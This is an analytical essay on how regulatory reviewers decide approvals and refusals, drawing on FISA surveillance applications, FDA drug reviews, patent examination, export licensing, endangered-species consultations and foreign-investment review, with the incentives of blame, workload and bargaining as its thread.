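In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The court had approved all four applications. The Justice Department later conceded that the evidence for at least the last two had not established probable cause, which makes them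 false approvals by the government's own account.

The Page investigation was unusual, so the Inspector General's staff checked 29 other applications from eight FBI offices. The FBI requires agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in an application. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the Bureau could not find four of the files. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25 of the other applications, an average of about 20 per application.

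The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the Justice Department notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The department considered only four material and concluded that none undermined the court's findings of probable cause. In one of the four, an agent had written that the target supported a particular group, when the evidence showed support for a cause. In another, the application omitted that the target had made certain remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

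It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because the Department was reviewing its own applications. The auditors also checked only whether documents supported the facts that agents had included. They did not look for omitted facts, which were a large part of the trouble in the Page case. Their sample shows that agents were careless, but not how often the court approved surveillance that it would have refused if it had known all the facts.

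The FBI and the Justice Department had their own accuracy checks, but they told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, giving agents time to collect missing documents. Reviewers still found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. FBI headquarters received the results, but Horowitz found that nobody there had analysed them together to see whether the safeguards worked.

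The court can appoint an adviser from outside the government when a case raises a new or significant legal question. It did so seven times in 2024. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique after appointing an adviser, according to ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The adviser may have changed the outcome, but the court appoints advisers in difficult cases, where it is more likely to refuse the government anyway.

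### Capture by the industry

How hard reviewers look for missing evidence depends partly on whom they want to please. The best-known theory of lenient regulators is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Each firm gains a lot from a favourable rule, and there are few enough firms to organise, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting over.

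Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where road competition threatened the railways less. This fits the theory, although it concerns the content of a rule rather than how reviewers apply it.

Capture can also make a reviewer stricter, because established firms often want it to keep new competitors out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the American airline industry, had not admitted any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. A captured reviewer might approve everything the existing firms request and refuse every newcomer, and neither pattern would be visible in the overall approval rate.

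Later tests of capture theory have given mixed results. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. This is good evidence about approval gates, because patent examiners decide applications one at a time. But in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found something closer to the opposite among enforcement lawyers at the US securities regulator, who seem to have been tough to show off their skills when they hoped for a private job. The simplest version of capture theory also doesn't easily explain why Congress opened airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, when many established firms objected.

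Favouritism towards large firms doesn't prove capture either. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) showed that a regulator that cares only about patients and its own reputation may still approve established companies' products faster. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which Carpenter edited with David Moss, argues that anyone alleging capture should define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move. A high approval rate doesn't establish any of these.

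### Reputation and the mistake everyone can see

Carpenter's own explanation of the FDA, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), starts from how Congress, doctors, patients, scientists and drug companies judge the agency's competence and motives. A good reputation gives the agency authority that the law alone does not, so officials try hard to protect that reputation.

Thalidomide did more than anything else to build that reputation. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Under the 1938 law, a drug was still approved automatically if the agency did not respond, but the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more data. Before she was satisfied, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey became a national hero, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress strengthened the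 agency's powers in 1962.

Drug reviewers are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. If an approved drug injures people, they and their doctors may trace the harm to the drug and then to the agency. If the agency delays a good drug, the patients who die in the meantime usually don't know that it would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

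If reputation matters this much, reviewers should move faster when patients make delays visible. This happened with AIDS. In October 1988, activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters that slow approvals were killing people, and the agency created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found more generally that the FDA approved drugs sooner when the diseases they treated had more press coverage and richer patient organisations. Press coverage may partly reflect how urgently patients need a treatment, which a regulator indifferent to its reputation would also consider, but urgency doesn't as easily explain why richer patient organisations were associated with faster approval.

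### Most drugs fail before the final review

The FDA eventually approves about nine in ten drug applications, which is compatible with caution because most drugs fail before a company applies. The figures below show what would happen to 1,000 drugs entering human trials at the success rates reported in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, and its partners.

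| Stage | Drugs entering | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I (mainly safety, in few people) | 1,000 | 52.0% |
| Phase II (first evidence that it works) | 520 | 28.9% |
| Phase III (large trials) | 150 | 57.8% |
| FDA review | 87 | 90.6% |
| Approved | 79 | |

One study, which counts a drug separately for each disease it might treat, found that only about 8% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. Companies abandon many of the rest for lack of effect, some for safety and others for commercial reasons. The FDA refuses few applications at the start of the process too. Henry and Ottaviani cite figures showing that, of 1,410 applications to start human testing in 2013, the FDA put 8.9% on hold and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

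The 91% also includes drugs that passed only after a second or third attempt. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000–2012* (2014), by Leonard Sacks and colleagues, covers 302 applications for entirely new drugs. The FDA approved half on first submission and 74% eventually. The two studies cover different years and types of drug, so the gap between 74% and 91% is not itself evidence of loosening.

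The failures in Phase III are the best sign in these figures that the FDA's standard constrains companies. By that stage a company has spent years on a drug and badly wants to sell it, but about 42% of drugs still go no further. If companies expected the agency to approve drugs with weak results, they would submit more of these drugs for approval. This argument does not apply to most medical devices, which the FDA clears by comparing them with devices already on sale.

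The standard of evidence can also change even when reviewers fear visible mistakes. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (2020) that 81% of new drugs approved in 1995–1997 had support from at least two main trials. By 2015–2017 the share had fallen to 53%. Congress had added an option for approval based on one trial in 1997, so part of the fall reflected an open change of policy. The mix of drugs also shifted toward treatments for rare diseases and cancer, for which large trials are harder to run.

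### Is the FDA too cautious?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the FDA in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the American law could not explain the whole decline. At the time, drugs reached British patients sooner than American ones. This gap later closed, partly because Congress gave the FDA money and deadlines for its reviews.

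*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, suggests that the FDA is too cautious about drugs for some diseases and not cautious enough about drugs for others. They compared the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one, disease by disease. The conventional standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They calculated that the best figure would be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and a stricter 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

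These results depend on the values assigned to side effects and lost years of life, and other people might reasonably choose different ones. Still, the difference between the two cancers is large enough that the general point probably holds. The charge that reviewers are too cautious is strongest where patients are dying and have no alternative, and weak where they can safely wait or already have a decent treatment.

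### What tips a reviewer towards yes or no

Both the surveillance court and the FDA approve most final applications, but their reviewers risk blame for opposite errors. Suppose a reviewer wants only to avoid blame, and expects blame *A* for a false approval and *R* for a false refusal. If *p* is the probability that the product is safe, approving carries less expected blame than refusing when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*).

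If false approvals do 19 times as much harm as false refusals, and outsiders notice every error, the reviewer will require a 95% chance of safety before approving. But if outsiders notice every false refusal and only one false approval in ten, the ratio of blame falls from 19:1 to 1.9:1, and a 66% chance is enough. If they notice every false approval and only one false refusal in ten, the ratio rises to 190:1, and the reviewer will require 99.5%. The written rule and the harm from each type of error are the same in all three cases.

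Reviewers lean towards approval when the harm from a mistaken approval is slow, secret or hard to trace, and when a disappointed applicant can complain to powerful people. The surveillance court has some of these features. Targets rarely learn that a judge wrongly approved surveillance of them, while a refusal that preceded a terrorist attack could become notorious. It is unclear whether this affects the judges, since they have lifetime appointments and rarely explain their decisions in public.

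Reviewers lean towards refusal when a false approval quickly injures identifiable people and when those who would have benefited from approval do not know it. This was roughly the FDA's position before the AIDS protests. The protests increased the blame reviewers faced for delay, which in the formula lowers the chance of safety they require before approving. Any gate can drift in the same way, without a change in the rule or new evidence about the products.

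Fear of blame helps little if the applicant controls the evidence. Suppose a nervous reviewer demands two separate passes on the earlier test, which wrongly passes one in 20 unsafe products. If the applicant reports honestly, a product that passes both has a 99.8% chance of being safe. If the applicant can secretly make five attempts at each pass, that chance is about 95%, no better than after one honestly reported test.

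## Deadlines, workload and rare refusals

Reviewers try to limit their workload as well as their share of blame. When an agency receives more applications than its staff can examine properly, its decisions depend partly on which answer takes less work, which at many gates is approval.

### What a refusal costs the reviewer

Under *Part 750*, the procedural rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), denying an export application requires several steps that approving one does not. Officials who intend to deny an application must write to the exporter within five days of deciding, giving the legal basis and, as far as secrecy allows, the specific considerations that led to the denial. The exporter then has 20 days to respond. Unless the bureau changes its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the exporter has another 45 days to appeal.

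The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review many of the same applications, and for them too, agreeing is easier than objecting. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If it sends nothing within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, and a department that loses there can appeal only through a written request from a Senate-confirmed official. In fiscal year 2023, the bureau processed 37,943 applications, the committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 were appealed to the next level, according to BIS's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. The bureau denied 580 applications that year, or 1.5%.

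Paperwork is only one possible reason for such low numbers, since exporters also avoid filing hopeless cases. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because that was how they could get all the information about an application (*Export Controls*, 2025), so even some of the recorded objections were not really attempts to refuse.

### Patent examiners with less time

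The imbalance is greater in American patent law, under which a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" the examiner finds a reason to refuse. To reject an application, the examiner usually has to find earlier patents or publications that describe the invention or make it obvious, and then explain the problem in writing. An examiner who stops searching too early has nothing to cite. Rejection doesn't end the case either, because the applicant can amend the application, argue, and pay for further rounds of examination.

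Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied how time affects these decisions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), using records of about 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through promotions. Examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application, and the patent office expects them to work faster each time it promotes them. In a field where a mid-level examiner (grade GS-12) gets 20 hours per application, a junior examiner (GS-7) gets about 29 and a senior one (GS-14) about 15.

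After promotion, examiners searched less, made fewer of the rejections that take the most time, and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality. Senior examiners can also sign decisions without a supervisor, so lack of time may not explain the whole increase in grants. But one would expect examiners to search less if they were short of time.

*Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015) argues that repeat filings give a patent office a reason to grant applications when resources are short, because it can never finally reject them. The paper reports signs of a bias toward granting, especially for the kinds of invention whose applicants were most likely to refile.

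Hurried review can be reasonable. Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that few patents ever matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let courts examine those few closely than to examine every application thoroughly. Frakes and Wasserman repeated his calculation with their own estimates in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) and concluded that giving examiners more time would more than pay for itself. Even if Lemley is right about patents, his argument works only where someone can correct a false approval later without too much expense or harm, as a court can by canceling a patent. It doesn't work for a machine tool that an exporter has already shipped to a weapons factory, because a court can't bring the tool back.

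### Drug approvals just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. The original goal was to decide most standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug by sending the company a letter that lists the application's deficiencies. Missing deadlines can put the agency's funding at risk, because it depends on the fees and Congress has to renew them every five years.

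In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
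|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the study's data contained errors and that correcting them left no significant association. The researchers reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion.

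The difficulty of the drugs probably doesn't explain the pattern either. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably among the most difficult. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, gives more independent support, partly because it examines approvals before public holidays, whose dates have no obvious connection with a drug's difficulty. In several countries, regulators approved unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and those drugs later had more serious side effects.

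These studies are less informative about refusals because they follow only approved drugs. They can't show how many of those drugs regulators would have refused with another month to think. The extra time might instead have led to a better warning label. The 2012 analysis suggests that deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation, when the agency consults outside advisers and decides how to describe a drug's risks.

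### When there is seldom anything to find

Even a reviewer with enough time may overlook a rare defect. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner after many pictures without a tool.

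Some of these errors may come from pressing the "no" key out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, which removed most of the effect. Wolfe's group later found that in a harder task, many errors remained even when people could correct them.

Results for experts are mixed. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped known cancer cases into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% in a test session where half the cases were cancers. However, David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003). In that study, specialists read chest images, and the abnormality they were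 looking for appeared in 2% to 28% of them.

Licensing differs greatly from both tasks. A licensing officer spends hours or days on a file, can go back to it, and often knows from the destination or the buyer that a case deserves attention. The laboratory result probably applies best to routine files, where someone skims hundreds of similar applications for the one name or part number that should stop a shipment. It applies less well to an application that several departments dispute.

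One laboratory result points the other way. For *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to decide whether to allow proposed scientific studies, as an ethics committee would. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the borderline ones. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), by Wanyi Lyu and colleagues, offers a possible way to reconcile the findings. When targets were rare, people who were told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, while people who got no feedback became more willing. Licensing officers rarely learn whether an approval was a mistake. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect that reviewers will overlook rare defects, but not that they will become more tolerant of the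 defects they notice.

### An overloaded bureau that slowed down

If overload always led to approvals, we would expect the US export bureau to have become steadily more permissive. Its funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, but its licensing division went from 217 positions to 218. Most of the new posts went to enforcement and to a new office for communications technology. Applications processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 per licensing-division position to about 174. GAO found that the bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after the 2017 fiscal year. Officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

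There is little sign that the extra work made BIS more lenient. In the 2002 fiscal year, it reviewed 10,767 applications, approved 81% and denied 1.9%. In 2023 it handled three and a half times as many, approved 85% and denied 1.5%, but the mix of goods and destinations had changed so much that the difference may not reflect a change in leniency. The department's inspector general checked 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that the bureau approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that broke the regulations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the sample was random, up to about 4% of the approvals, or roughly 700, could still have been improper.

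The bureau seems to have coped partly by spending more time on some applications than others. In fiscal year 2022, applications involving China took nearly twice as long as the overall average of about 40 days, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

Processing then slowed across the whole system. The average time rose from 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year to 60 in calendar year 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, from its 2024 level, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Nearly a fifth of the licensing division left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and ten of its twelve most senior posts changed hands.

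These departures don't explain most of the increase in the average, which had already risen by 22 of the 24 days by 2024, before most of the staff left. However, the average covers only applications that the bureau has decided. Suppose it decides 80 applications in 40 days each and leaves another 20 undecided. The published average is 40 days, however long the 20 have been waiting. If the bureau then decides them after 300 days, the average for all 100 rises to 92. The official figures could therefore have stayed almost flat in 2025 while the queue got much worse.

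Exporters report long waits for licences. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, most of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56% reported averages of more than 180 days. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council that July, and 31% had licences that had been pending for one to two years. Both samples are small, and both came through trade groups that want faster licensing. CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

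Some of the delay was deliberate. The bureau began pausing many reviews around 5 February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Bloomberg's sources said the pause lasted for months and that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that closer control from the top had caused a backlog, and attributed the drop in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. The fall in applications would explain why the bureau made fewer decisions, but it should also have shortened the queue.

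The effect of losing staff is hard to separate from the effect of holding cases back. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the bureau about both in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for guidance from the bureau's leaders. Companies that mainly exported to China reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, although the second group had only seven companies.

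Holding an application is also easier for the bureau than denying it. The rules require officials to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, with exceptions that pause the count, but they don't allow the exporter to ship if officials miss the deadline. Congress has also exempted export licensing from the general law under which people can sue agencies for unreasonable delay. An exporter gets reasons and a right of appeal after a denial, but not while the application is pending. Delays mostly hurt exporters, and more than half of the companies in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of them.

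### Approvals or a queue

Overload can lead to approvals or to a queue, depending on what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond and how much work each possible response takes. Suppose 100 applications arrive and 20 of them are unfit. Approving an application takes two hours, and refusing one takes ten, including the time to find the defect, write the reasons and deal with the applicant's reply. Handling all 100 properly takes 360 hours. If the staff have exactly that much time and a fifth of them leave, only 288 hours remain.

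| Situation | Refused | Approved | Unfit but approved | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff cut, late applications wait | 16 | 64 | 0 | 20 |
| Staff cut, silence counts as approval | 16 | 84 | 4 | 0 |
| Staff cut, reviewers must decide every application | 11 | 89 | 9 | 0 |

If applications stay pending after the deadline, the reviewers handle 80 of the 100 properly and leave 20 undecided. They still approve 80% of the cases they decide, so the approval rate doesn't reveal the backlog. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the 20 undecided applications go through, including four unfit ones.

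False approvals are most common when reviewers have to answer every application themselves. In 288 hours, they can refuse only 11 of the 100 applications (11 × 10 + 89 × 2 = 288), so they approve the other nine unfit ones. They save time by approving applications they should refuse, whereas a missed deadline lets through good and bad applications alike. In reality, some reviewers would work late or write shorter refusals. If refusing took less time than approving, the same pressure would produce false refusals.

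Patent examiners come closest to having to decide every application, because the patent office measures how many each examiner completes. FDA reviewers also have deadlines, but they can meet them by sending a deficiency letter instead of approving the drug, so lack of time should distort their decisions less. The export bureau's deadline is weakly enforced, and the bureau developed a queue of applications.

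Silence counted as approval under the 1938 drug law, and American chemicals law worked much the same way until 2016. The June 2026 order on AI models also lets a company release its model after 30 days even if the government hasn't finished testing it. Such a rule is less dangerous if reviewers can spot the suspicious cases early. In the example, they could spend 200 hours refusing the 20 unfit applications and let some of the good ones go through unread. It also helps if reviewers can easily say "not yet", as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

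A bipartisan House bill would direct the export bureau to decide applications within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews, according to Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bureau already has a 90-day limit, so the bill's effect depends largely on what happens when the bureau misses it. If the bureau were penalized for late decisions but got no more licensing officers, it would probably decide faster and make more errors. These would mostly be false approvals for routine goods, but might be false refusals for exports to China, which the bureau's leaders already seem reluctant to approve.

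## Approval with conditions in place of refusal

Refusing an application takes work and often leads to a dispute, so a reviewer with doubts has good reason to approve it with conditions instead. Applicants usually prefer that too. The surveillance court modifies many more applications than it refuses, and AI developers have added safeguards to restricted models.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million by building on a wetland, and the reviewer wants a smaller building that would cut the profit by $4 million. If the developer believes the reviewer will otherwise refuse, it will agree, because $6 million is better than nothing. The reviewer saves part of the wetland and doesn't have to defend a refusal on appeal. Suppose instead the developer knows that the reviewer never refuses anyone but can impose a delay that would cost the developer $1 million. The developer will then agree only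 to changes that cost less than $1 million. Both reviewers approve every project with conditions, but the first can get much larger changes.

Negotiations over conditions should sometimes fail. If only a $12 million change would bring a project within the stated threshold, the developer will drop it or a strict reviewer will refuse it. If a gate never stops a project, then cheap fixes are always available, applicants don't submit projects they expect to fail, or the reviewer accepts conditions that don't bring projects within the threshold.

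### Two findings of jeopardy in 88,290 consultations

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to fund, authorise or carry out anything likely to jeopardise a protected species or ruin its critical habitat. An agency whose project may affect such a species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, mainly for marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The consultation stays informal if the service agrees that the project is unlikely to do harm. Otherwise the service formally reviews the project. If it finds that the project is likely to jeopardise the species, it must suggest feasible alternatives, and if there are none, only a cabinet-level committee can exempt the project.

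Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Only 6,829 were formal. Only two ended in a finding of jeopardy, and neither finding stopped a project. The wildlife service accepted the Forest Service's use of fire retardants after a revision, and a California water project that threatened a fish called the delta smelt could go ahead with changes.

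Clark (2016), writing for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, where Malcom and Li also worked, compared this record with earlier ones.

| Period | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Projects blocked or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1981 | 10,762 | 173 (1.6%) | 2 |
| 1987–1991 | 73,560 | 350 (0.5%) | 18 |
| 2008–2015 | 88,290 | 2 (0.002%) | 0 |

The service hardly ever stopped projects in any of these periods, but it used to find jeopardy far more often. The fall could mean that the standard drifted or that agencies learned to propose less harmful projects. The totals are also somewhat erratic. *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (Li, 2017) reports that just two consultations produced 63% of the findings in 1987–1991. It also cites a study of fish species, covering both services from 2005 to 2009, that found jeopardy in 7.2% of formal opinions, so findings had not disappeared everywhere.

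### Wetland permits

The US Army Corps of Engineers decides most applications to fill wetlands under the Clean Water Act. The test for approval lends itself to bargaining. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, applicants must show that they have avoided damage where they can, minimised the rest, and will compensate for whatever remains.

In fiscal year 1994 the Corps processed 10,920 applications for individual permits and denied 98, or 0.9%. Houck and Rolland (1995), in *Federalism in Wetlands Regulation*, concluded that the programme works mainly by negotiating conditions. These figures are more than thirty years old, and outsiders have trouble checking how the Corps reaches its decisions now. In December 2025 environmental groups formally asked the Corps to stop withholding documents that explain its final permit decisions, according to the Center for Biological Diversity.

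Denial counts also leave out applicants who give up. EPA (2015) listed 158 permit notices, most of them still pending. The Corps had issued 17 permits, applicants had withdrawn five applications, and no denials were reported. The sample is small, and it doesn't show why applicants withdrew.

These figures don't include modified projects, many of which probably change before anyone files. In its *USACE Regulatory Program General Forms* (2024), the Corps expected 17,272 requests a year for pre-application meetings, compared with 5,477 applications on its standard form and 36,860 notices under nationwide permits, which approve classes of minor work in advance. Other agencies also press for changes, and GAO's *Wetlands Protection* (1993) reported that three Corps districts generally accepted the recommendations of environmental and wildlife agencies.

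### Foreign takeovers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can clear a deal, negotiate protections, which it calls mitigation, or refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it. CFIUS reported these outcomes for the 207 full notices that companies filed in 2025. (Companies also filed 140 shorter declarations.)

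| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn and refiled | 51 |
| Abandoned because no acceptable protections could be agreed | 7 |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| All others | 129 |

The effective refusal rate was about 6%, although only two of the 207 notices (1%) ended in a prohibition. Companies refiled 51 of the notices without their being resolved, which leaves 156. Nine of those ended in a prohibition or in a deal that collapsed over security terms. Bargaining evidently does fail here, which suggests that companies take the threat of refusal seriously. Presidents rarely have to carry it out. From 2016 to 2025, they issued nine decisions on 2,263 notices, while companies withdrew 555.

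Companies withdrew and refiled 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Most withdrawals in 2025 came after the committee had told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Negotiations therefore seem to be outlasting the statutory limit, normally 90 days, more often than before.

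Mitigation agreements have become less common. The committee cleared about 15% of notices with mitigation in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. A February 2025 policy is meant to end open-ended agreements for investments from adversary countries, but Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) notes that the decline began earlier. Pillsbury, another law firm, attributes some of the lower 2025 figures to lapses in government funding. The committee may also have reviewed safer deals or become more willing to clear risky ones without protections, but the totals don't show which.

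### Better projects or a reluctant reviewer?

One of the two explanations Li gave Congress for the scarcity of jeopardy findings is that federal agencies now plan less harmful projects. In 2013, for example, the Army Corps drew up conservation measures for three protected species on the lower Mississippi, and five months later it committed to them as part of its consultation on flood control and navigation. The wildlife service then quickly issued a no-jeopardy opinion.

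But Li doubted that this explained every case, since some controversial projects came from organisations that mainly wanted them built. The service's budget was shrinking and political pressure was growing, so it might be approving projects that it should have changed further. This concession is significant because Li co-authored the 2015 study and was defending the law before Congress at the time.

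*Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, a reply in the same journal from critics on the other side, praised the data collection but argued that the data revealed nothing about economic impact and so could not show that consultations were cheap. That seems right, because a project that an agency redesigned at great expense to avoid a jeopardy finding looks the same in the data as one that was never changed.

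Better evidence shows that reviewers at least disagree with applicants. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* covers 17 years of consultations with the marine service. In more than a fifth of them, the proposing agency's assessment differed from the service's in a way that could have given species too little or too much protection. The service's review was therefore more than a formality, but it still rarely found jeopardy, and correcting an assessment is easier than stopping a project.

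An auditor could test this more directly by comparing each first proposal with the version the reviewer approved, and estimating how much harm the changes prevented and what they cost. Large, expensive changes would suggest that applicants feared refusal. Small changes would be harder to interpret, because the project might have needed little improvement. The auditor would also have to check whether the approved version met the threshold.

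Another test compares projects just above and just below the threshold for review. Suppose projects that fill more than half an acre of wetland need a full review and smaller ones don't. If the review improves projects, those just over the threshold should do less damage per acre than those just under it, after allowing for the small difference in size. Developers can bias this comparison by shrinking their plans to 0.49 acres, since those who do so may differ from those who don't. However, an unusual number of projects just below the threshold would itself be evidence that the threshold changes what people build.

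The Corps wants its nationwide permits to have this effect. In *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), it describes them as an incentive to reduce damage. In fiscal year 2024, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a nationwide permit notice and 253 days to process a standard individual permit, according to PolicyRisk's *Army Corps Tweaks Permits to Ease Building While Protecting Waters*. A developer may therefore shrink a project to avoid the delay, even if it does not fear refusal.

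### Drugs approved before the final trials

Some conditions require the applicant to produce evidence after approval. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm that benefit.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 of them (61%) had full approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still waiting for a result. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

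So the condition works in most cases, but slowly. Of the uses that have been decided, 23% were withdrawn, often after patients had been taking the drugs for years. Some of the 34 undecided cases were approved recently, so they aren't necessarily overdue. Still, a long wait is a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among drugs that won full approval, those that had safety concerns or little apparent benefit at the start took longer to get it.

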